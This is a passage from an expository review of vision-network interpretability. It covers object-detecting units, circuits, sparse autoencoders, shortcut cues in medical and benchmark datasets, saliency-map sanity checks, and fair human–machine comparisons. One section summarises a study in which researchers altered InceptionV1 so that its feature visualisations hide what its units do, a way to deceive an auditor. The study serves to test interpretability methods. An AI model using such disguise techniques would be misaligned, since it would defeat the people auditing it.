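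The mixed layer still contained everything the network needed to give the same answers. A network could therefore recognise objects without having a unit for any of them, so failing to find a cow unit isn't evidence that it can't recognise cows.

A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau and others tested this in a 2020 study by removing units from a network trained to classify scenes. Without the 20 units most important for ski resorts, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81% to 54%, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy across all scenes hardly changed. These units clearly mattered for recognising ski resorts, whatever they detected.

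### How one network detects a car

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to explain how a unit comes to respond to an object. They studied InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which had favoured texture over shape in the experiment with cue-conflict images. They worked out what the units in one layer respond to, then read the weights connecting those units to a unit in the next layer. The earlier unit raises the later unit's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In a convolutional network, each such pair of units has a separate weight for each relative position, for example 25 weights for a five-by-five grid.

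One unit in the middle layers responds to cars. It draws on units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels:

- Windows raise its activation if they are at the top of the area it covers, and lower it if they are at the bottom.
- Car bodies raise it, especially at the bottom.
- Wheels raise it at the bottom and lower it at the top.

These made-up weights illustrate the effect. A window adds 2 to the unit's total if it is at the top and subtracts 1 if it is at the bottom. A car body adds 1 at the top and 2 at the bottom, and a wheel subtracts 1 at the top and adds 2 at the bottom.

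| What the area shows | Windows | Car body | Wheels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upright car | +2 | +2 | +2 | 6 |
| The same car upside down | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| A building covered in windows | +2 − 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A stack of tyres | 0 | 0 | −1 + 2 | 1 |

The network replaces negative totals with zero, so the upside-down car produces no response. A unit that only detected which textures or parts were present would have the same total for the upright and upside-down cars, because both have the same windows, body and wheels. The car unit's response depends on how the parts are arranged, so the circuit is evidence against the view that such networks learn only texture.

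Olah and colleagues found that units for dogs' heads use position in a similar way. One chain of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored chain to heads facing right. Each chain lowers the other's activations, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Separate chains would be unnecessary if the network relied only on the presence of eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement.

The car circuit doesn't show how much the whole network relies on the arrangement of parts. Later layers combine the car unit with many others, so InceptionV1 could contain this unit and still label a car-shaped image by its texture when shape and texture conflict. The wheel and window units may also respond partly to texture. Olah and colleagues inferred the circuit from its weights, which is weaker evidence than changing the weights and checking whether the network then misses cars. They called their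 general claims speculative and wrote that they had examined only a small part of one model.

Researchers have tested a simpler circuit more thoroughly. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set the weights of a small network by hand, using only what they had learned about the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The handmade units responded to artificial curves of different sizes and orientations much as the trained ones did. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the curve detectors, but many things besides objects have curves.

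### Units with several meanings

Olah and colleagues chose their examples, so the few clear circuits they describe could be exceptions. Surveys of whole layers partly answer this objection, because they also count the units that match nothing. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, for instance, 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer didn't detect objects.

Units that respond to several unrelated things are harder to deal with. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images synthesised for it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't responding to something cats and cars share. If the nine pictures that activate it most strongly all happened to show cats, a researcher would call it a cat unit. Network Dissection can hide the problem too, because it gives each unit only its best-matching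 label.

This problem also arises one layer after the car circuit, where the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which several features share units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can usually distinguish a unit's response to a car from its response to a dog.

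### Can synthesised images mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that the images synthesised for its units did not show what those units responded to in photographs. In one example, they added a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but whose synthesised image showed a doughnut. They trained a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthesised images with 99.5% accuracy. When the input was a photograph, the classifier's output blocked the signal from the network's doughnut unit, so the new unit copied the feather unit; when the input was a synthesised image, it blocked the feather unit's signal instead.

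They did the same for every unit in the last layer, and could make a unit's image show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical images without changing its accuracy.

This proves that a synthesised image can be unrelated to what a unit does with photographs, which would matter if an auditor used such images to inspect a network that its maker wanted to disguise. But nobody had tampered with the networks in the earlier studies. Geirhos and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, synthesised images and photographs of the same class activate largely different units on their way through the network. They conclude that the synthesised images do not explain how networks process photographs.

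That conclusion is probably too strong. Synthesised images excite their units far more than photographs do, so the network probably processes the two somewhat differently before the signal reaches the unit, even when the synthesised image shows the right feature. This is a good reason not to rely on these images alone. The interpretation of the car unit also rests on its weights, which show how each part affects it at each position, but identifying those parts as windows and wheels depends on having interpreted the earlier units correctly.

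### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described more abstract units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These have no texture or outline in common, so neither can explain the unit's response. But a printed word is not a spider, so the unit stands for something closer to a topic than an object.

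Such units can cause mistakes. Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, such as the name on a shop front, so writing was a useful cue in training, but it became a shortcut when the task was to name the object.

The confidence figure exaggerates the mistake, because CLIP had to divide its confidence among the options the researchers gave it, and none described an apple with a label on it. But one option was "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, and CLIP still rated "iPod" higher, whereas a person choosing between the two would pick the apple.

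### Sparse autoencoders

Since a unit can have several meanings, researchers now often look for features spread over many units. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that represents a trained network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its training penalises both errors in rebuilding the activations and the use of many features at once. Le and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, but on pixels instead of another network's activations.

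Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars, and another to dogs and cars. The autoencoder can learn a "cat" feature for when only the first is active, a "dog" feature for when only the second is, and a "car" feature for when both are. But a photograph of a cat with a dog also activates both units. Because the autoencoder is penalised for using more features, it tends to describe this photograph as "car" rather than as "cat" and "dog". This confusion is less likely when a network has hundreds of units, but the example shows that the features depend partly on the penalty used to train the autoencoder.

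Several groups applied the method to vision models in 2025. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues found that the features they extracted from CLIP were much more likely than its original units to respond to a single kind of thing. Changing individual features inside CLIP also altered the text written by LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process pictures. Looking only at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly could not have shown this effect.

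Fel and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that identical autoencoders trained on similar data could produce sharply different lists of features, and proposed a way to make the lists more consistent. A feature that appears in one run but not the next is weak evidence about how the vision model itself represents objects.

Another 2025 paper by Fel and co-authors, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2. Some features that mattered for classifying an object were active everywhere in the picture except on the object. Such a feature depends on the object, because the object determines where the feature is inactive, but a method that matches activity to labelled regions could easily classify it as a background detector.

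## How have researchers found out that a network was using the wrong cue?

A network can contain features for both dogs and grass, so researchers can't tell which ones it relies on just by finding them. In the best-documented cases, they found the wrong cue by tracing an answer back to the pixels, testing the network on pictures from a new source, or editing the suspected cue. Saliency maps led to several of these discoveries, but they have also missed wrong cues and raised false alarms. Editing the cue has usually given the most convincing evidence.

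### The horse and the source tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a convolutional network that had first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarised small patches of each picture statistically and passed the summary to an SVM, without using a neural network. The convolutional network had a higher average precision over all the categories (72 against 60), but the two were almost level for horses, at 81.6 and 80.5.

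To find out what each classifier used, Bach and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the classifier's score for "horse" among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and continues down to the pixels. In the method's basic form, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

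In an invented example, unit A contributes 8 to a score of 10, and unit B contributes the other 2. Three quarters of unit A's input comes from a corner of the picture and a quarter from the horse. Unit B's input comes equally from the horse and the grass.

| Part of the picture | Share through unit A | Share through unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 1 |

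The rule becomes unstable when evidence for and against nearly cancels out. If a unit receives +5 from one pixel and −4.9 from another, its total is 0.1, so the pixels get 50 times and −49 times the unit's share. Bach and colleagues used a modified rule that avoids this, but the shares no longer add up exactly. They checked the maps by replacing parts of a picture with noise, starting with the parts with the largest shares. The Fisher vector classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order.

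For a picture of a horse, the network's map highlighted the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where a copyright tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

The same group tested this explanation further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). They report that the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse once they had removed the tag, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". They had produced a chosen wrong answer by controlling the cue, as Pfungst did when he made Clever Hans tap 20.

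The tag explains only part of the classifier's score. A classifier that recognised only tags would have found about a fifth of the horses. Many of the other pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles to identify horses. It used the water to identify boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Sorting thousands of maps

People can't carefully inspect a map for every picture in a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups the maps automatically. A program shrinks all the maps for one category to the same size and puts similar ones together. It also measures how clearly the groups are separated, since a clear separation suggests that the classifier recognises the category in several ways. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

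The program found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The last two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

The method also revealed that the neural network was using a wrong cue. This network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. In photographs of aeroplanes, the filling was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

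In 2015 the group had concluded from the maps that the network relied on the object and ignored its surroundings. They had inspected maps for all 20 categories without noticing the blue strips. Automatic grouping revealed their mistake, but it works best when a cue appears in similar places in many pictures. A cue spread over the whole picture, such as its contrast, might not produce a distinctive group.

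### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Testing a network on images from another site can reveal a problem even if nobody has guessed the cue. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, using labels based on radiologists' reports.

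34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% from each of the other sources. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling program also applied the pneumonia label more liberally to Mount Sinai X-rays. The hospital an X-ray came from was therefore a strong surface cue for pneumonia.

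Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last row of the table gives the AUC of a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by hospital. Within a single hospital, this rule gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

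| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The rule scored 0.861 because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and the NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but within each hospital it was no better than the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. So most of its apparent advantage must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

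Another network that Zech and colleagues trained identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. But removing the tokens would have left many other clues. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 squares each, an average of 36 squares per X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

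In their best experiment, Zech and colleagues controlled how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC on Indiana X-rays |
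|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals when the rates were more unequal. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut whenever it helped.

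The Indiana scores are less precise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in score when tested on Indiana's X-rays, but it still scored highest there. The drop was large mostly because the network's score on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on was inflated, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that a network is worse than others at a new site.

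### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had collected their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this design to see what such networks learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their first collection combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second used positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain.

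Networks trained on the first collection did well on held-out X-rays from it but lost half of their performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish collection also did badly on the first, although the researchers had expected the Spanish collection to contain fewer shortcuts. The negative Spanish X-rays came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

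A network can perform worse at a new site even if it hasn't learned the wrong cue. For example, the published X-rays might show more obvious disease, while some infected patients in Spain might have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test counting only Spanish patients whose radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, and simpler networks did no better.

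Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the markers that show left and right. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds more.

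Tests at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still tell a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if COVID-19 is more common in one sex at every site, a network can use sex as a cue at all of them. Zech and colleagues give the example of the chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that learned to detect the tube would do well on X-rays from any hospital that treats its patients, but could miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

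DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the networks used shortcuts. Half of the performance disappeared at the new site. The researchers showed that shortcuts could account for some of the other half, but they did not show how much shortcuts contributed. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

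### Ink on the skin

If researchers already suspect a cue, they can add it to a picture or remove it and compare the network's answers. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink before removing the mole, so a network trained on their photographs could learn to associate ink with cancer. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial convolutional network on pictures of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles. They gave it pictures of each lesion without ink, with ink, and cropped to remove the surroundings.

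| Pictures | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The lesions were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. Ink raised the network's scores, which pushed many harmless moles over the threshold for "melanoma". It affected the ranking much less, and the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The network was therefore still using the lesions, but its threshold was wrong for pictures with ink.

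Whether surgical ink is a problem depends on the collection of photographs. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* trained a network on photographs that included surgical markings. The researchers thought the ink was probably less of a problem because all the lesions needed removal. But they acknowledged that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker melanomas, and thickness is related to what the network had to predict.

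### Maps of a scrambled network

Researchers needed a way to check saliency maps, because a map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. For example, a program that draws the outlines in a photograph will trace a bird against a plain sky. Someone who mistook the drawing for a saliency map would think the network had used the bird, but the drawing would be the same for every network.

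*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and co-authors, introduced two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and makes a new map at each stage. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. The second compares maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

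The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two widely used methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Basic saliency methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation by discarding negative values on the way back through the layers, which makes the maps cleaner. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that left the calculation unmodified responded to scrambled weights. It also cautioned that results can depend on how the weights are randomised.

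*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome also depends on the pictures. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, even a scrambled network may respond mainly to the object, because nothing else varies, and similar maps would then be correct for both the trained and the scrambled network. The paper instead used pictures of two things, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good method should highlight different parts of the same picture for these two networks. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

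The two results are compatible because guided backpropagation can respond to large differences in what networks have learned and still produce outlines that don't depend on learning. A user with only one map can't tell which parts of it reflect what the network learned.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is right. A program that produced random speckles would pass, since no two of its maps would match. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of network and took the large changes in its maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The changes show only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that does so could still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

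### Cues that nobody suspected

A developer usually doesn't know which wrong cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in this situation. They planted cues in training pictures and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then evaluated three kinds of explanation as if the user did not know about the cue:

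- Saliency maps and similar methods.
- Concept methods, which measure how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept that the user chooses.
- Methods that list the training pictures with the most influence on an answer.

None of these methods was effective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, as with a slightly blurred background. A saliency map can highlight the background, but it can't show whether the network used the blur or the grass. Researchers can only test for blur with a concept method if they think of blur in the first place. The saliency methods also sometimes indicated that a network relied on a planted cue when it did not.

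The source tag is a partial counterexample, because nobody had suspected it before a map highlighted it. But the tag was small, always near a corner and easy to recognise once someone looked. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately built a bad classifier that relied on the snow behind huskies, and that snow was similarly easy to spot.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks that rely on a planted cue with those from networks that do not, and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting an unknown cue. This does not fully answer Adebayo and colleagues, because a program might be able to tell the two kinds of network apart from their explanations even if a person could not recognise the problem from a few maps. A developer with one suspect network also has no unaffected network to compare it with.

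### What would prove an explanation wrong?

People tend to accept a map that highlights what they would have used themselves. They can also justify almost any other map after seeing it, perhaps even one that highlighted the sky above a train. Bach and colleagues wrote that it made perfect sense for a classifier to use wheels to recognise a bicycle, tableware for a dining table and rails for a train. Wheels are part of a bicycle, but rails are part of a train's surroundings, and the same paper treated recognising boats by the water around them as a weakness.

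Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this reliance on intuition has sometimes led to illusory progress. They criticise saliency maps and the study of single units, and recommend using intuition only to suggest hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The hypothesis "the network looks at the horse" is too vague, because almost any saliency map with some colour on the horse fits it.

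If the classifier relies on the tag, removing the tag should lower the score for "horse", adding it to other pictures should raise that score, and changing an equally large patch elsewhere should usually have less effect. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the first two predictions by editing images. DeGrave and colleagues made the same kind of check as the third when they compared their marker swap with random patches. Without that comparison, the swap might only have shown that their network was sensitive to any pasted patch.

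Even a successful edit leaves some doubt about how much the cue matters in ordinary pictures. The marker swap used two X-rays, and a million-fold change in the odds for one patient doesn't measure how much the markers affect accuracy. Measuring that effect would require editing the markers in a whole test set and counting the additional errors.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to units inside networks. It argues that a testable claim about a fault needs a stable internal cause, predictable effects when researchers intervene on that cause, and clear criteria for success or failure. It says that methods that intervene on the network come closer to this standard than most, but still face structural limits. Features from sparse autoencoders can be unstable, which is one reason to doubt that researchers can always identify a stable cause.

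### Searching automatically, and what happens after removing a cue

Some researchers look for cues in the data before training a network for the real task. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that each respond to one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 cases from the rest, that property is a possible shortcut. The study found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

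A clean result applies only to the properties that a detective tests for. One of the three clean collections was BIMCV, from the same Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive X-rays. They had combined those with negative X-rays from another collection, so the combination could have introduced a shortcut even if BIMCV alone had none.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes AutoQC, a set of free tools that gives developers statistics about a large collection of X-rays and selects some for a person to check. The paper cites patient positioning and text on the image as typical shortcuts, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. Such tools reduce checking, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual feature matters.

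If a developer removes one misleading cue, the network may rely on another. In the invented case of the cows and camels, the background predicted the animal correctly in 95% of the photographs and the shape in 90%. Suppose a fence did so in 92%. If the developer balanced the backgrounds but not the fences, the fence would be the most accurate single cue, and the network might still not use the shape.

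In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues made pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object predicted the type of car. Methods designed to reduce reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues also found that a watermark affected the answers of nearly all the modern vision models they tested on ImageNet pictures, years after Bach and colleagues had found a model using the source tag on pictures of horses.

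## Are networks and people judged by the same standard?

Much of the evidence that networks rely on surface cues comes from comparing them with people, but the two have rarely been tested in the same way. They receive the pictures differently, have different amounts of time and choose from different answers. Any of these differences can lead to different scores, even if the network and the person have learned the same things. Fairer tests have removed some of the apparent differences between them, though even very accurate networks have tended to fail on different pictures from people.

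### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied to this problem the distinction linguists draw between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker may accidentally say "swimmed" or lose track of a very long sentence despite knowing the grammar.

Psychologists who study infants and animals design their tests around this distinction. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands would also explain it. So psychologists showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected them to fall. Chimpanzees don't speak, but their throats may be unsuited to speech, so researchers tried to teach one of them,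 Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which confirmed that chimpanzees and people differ in their ability to learn language.

A failure in a vision test can have causes that have little to do with the ability to recognise objects. People see sharply and in full colour only at the centre of their gaze, while a network receives the whole picture in equal detail. Some adversarial alterations are too small to change what an ordinary screen displays, so people who seemed to ignore them never saw them. A network like AlexNet must pick one of its labels even when it is shown a meaningless pattern. Many networks process a picture in a single pass, which is closer to a person's first glimpse than to a long look.

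Firestone proposed three ways to match the conditions under which networks and people are tested. Researchers can give networks human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by blurring the networks' input. They can give people a network's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by making people choose from the network's labels. Or they can give networks and people different versions of the task when identical materials would favour one of them.

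Researchers have since applied the distinction to newer systems. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites it alongside evidence that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

### A difference that disappeared

Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition collapsed suddenly. The "recognition gap", the drop in the recognition rate between one crop and a slightly smaller one, averaged 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for computer vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

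But the crops were chosen by testing people. Suppose people recognise an aeroplane by its cockpit and a network recognises it by its tail. If one crop just includes the cockpit and the other just loses it, people will recognise the first far more often than the second. If neither crop shows the tail, the network will fail on both and show no gap, even though its recognition might drop just as suddenly when the tail disappears.

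Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, therefore selected crops by testing them on the network itself, a BagNet, which classifies pictures from small patches. At each step, a program kept the smaller version that the network recognised best. It stopped when the network's confidence in the right label fell below 0.5 for every smaller version. On Ullman and colleagues' photographs, the network's average gap was 0.99.

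The two gaps measure slightly different things. The human gap is a drop in the share of people who recognise the crop, while the network's is a drop in one network's confidence, which in one example fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. A network that is nearly always certain will show a steep drop almost automatically. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people and networks recognise small crops in the same way, and they still depend on different details. But it does remove the evidence that only people depend on a few critical details.

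### Five checks, and two more comparisons

Funke and colleagues recommend five checks for anyone comparing people with machines:

- Isolate the property in question, because a person and a network differ in many ways at once.
- Match the experimental conditions, and state any differences that remain.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
- Test whether the finding holds for other tasks and pictures.
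- Resist human bias, such as the assumption that a machine must solve a task the way a person would.

These checks undermine Firestone's own example of a difference that persists under fair testing, which was judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network tested by Kim, Ricci and Serre was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone inferred a deep difference because eyesight could not explain the gap and people and networks chose between the same two answers. But those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, gave it 28,000 examples and got high accuracy on all the same-different problems in the original test.

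Firestone knew of this result and called the method inefficient. The method does need far more examples than people do, but comparing six examples with 28,000 is also unfair, because an adult has already spent years looking at things that match or don't. Nobody knows how many examples a person without that experience would need.

A network's score can also mislead when it matches or beats people's. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a line drawing contained a closed outline among distracting line fragments. It got 99.95% right, and people got 88% on the same kind of picture. When they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people got 91% with white lines in place of black ones.

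A BagNet also reached nearly 90%, although it cannot follow an outline across the picture. It could use a surface cue that the experimenters had accidentally created. The distracting fragments consisted only of long segments, so a loose end on a short segment usually meant that the main outline was open. ResNet-50 apparently used something else, because it handled altered pictures on which the BagNet failed. People are thought to solve the task by following the whole outline. The BagNet's result showed that this is not necessary, although Funke and colleagues had assumed it was.

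### Do they fail on the same pictures?

Two viewers with the same accuracy may make entirely different mistakes. In 2020 Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare mistakes picture by picture. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. With 100 pictures, each viewer makes ten errors, and kappa depends on how many of those errors are on the same pictures.

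| Errors in common, out of 10 each | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

When shape counted as the right answer on cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.33 between people, 0.62 between convolutional networks, and close to zero between networks and people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies.

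This conclusion needs some care, because a difference in accuracy between two viewers limits how high their kappa can be. Suppose a person names the shape in 80% of the images and a network in 20%. Even if the person also got right every image that the network did, the two agree on only 40% of the images. The expected agreement is 32%, so the highest possible kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.68, or 0.12. A value near zero on these images therefore partly reflects how seldom networks named the shape. The result for ordinary ImageNet photographs avoids this problem, since people and networks were about equally accurate on them. The networks with the best ImageNet scores were less consistent with people on those photographs than the other networks, but the comparison involved only two people.

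Kappa also does not show why two viewers fail on the same picture. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show anything, every viewer will get it wrong, whatever their strategy.

### Larger models, fewer errors

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made the comparison on a larger scale. They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with noise or low contrast. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories.

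The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. The number of training images made the biggest difference. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin. People might have done better with a longer look, since the time limit was meant to restrict them to a single pass like a network's, so the result doesn't show that the network could recognise more than people can. Some large models had also probably been trained on greyscale or low-contrast pictures, so not every alteration was new to them.

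Error consistency with people rose with network accuracy on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and cue-conflict images), but not on the other twelve. The ceiling on kappa may explain part of this pattern. People were more accurate than the networks on the five sets, so a better network came closer to human accuracy and its ceiling rose. On the other twelve, the best networks had overtaken people, so further gains lowered the ceiling. But a higher ceiling only allows a higher kappa, so it cannot alone explain why a few large models, including CLIP, came close on sketches to the level that people reach with one another.

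Noisy Student was accurate but had low error consistency with people. Most of the other networks made similar errors to one another, whatever their architecture. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that these networks had learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. As evidence, they found much less agreement between two copies of one architecture trained on very different pictures than between two different architectures trained on the same pictures.

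In 2023 Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported that image generators used as classifiers made more human-like errors than any earlier model. Evidence on current vision-language models is less direct. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared the error patterns of models and people on six chart-reading tests. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, came closest to people, but every model's error pattern still differed reliably from theirs.

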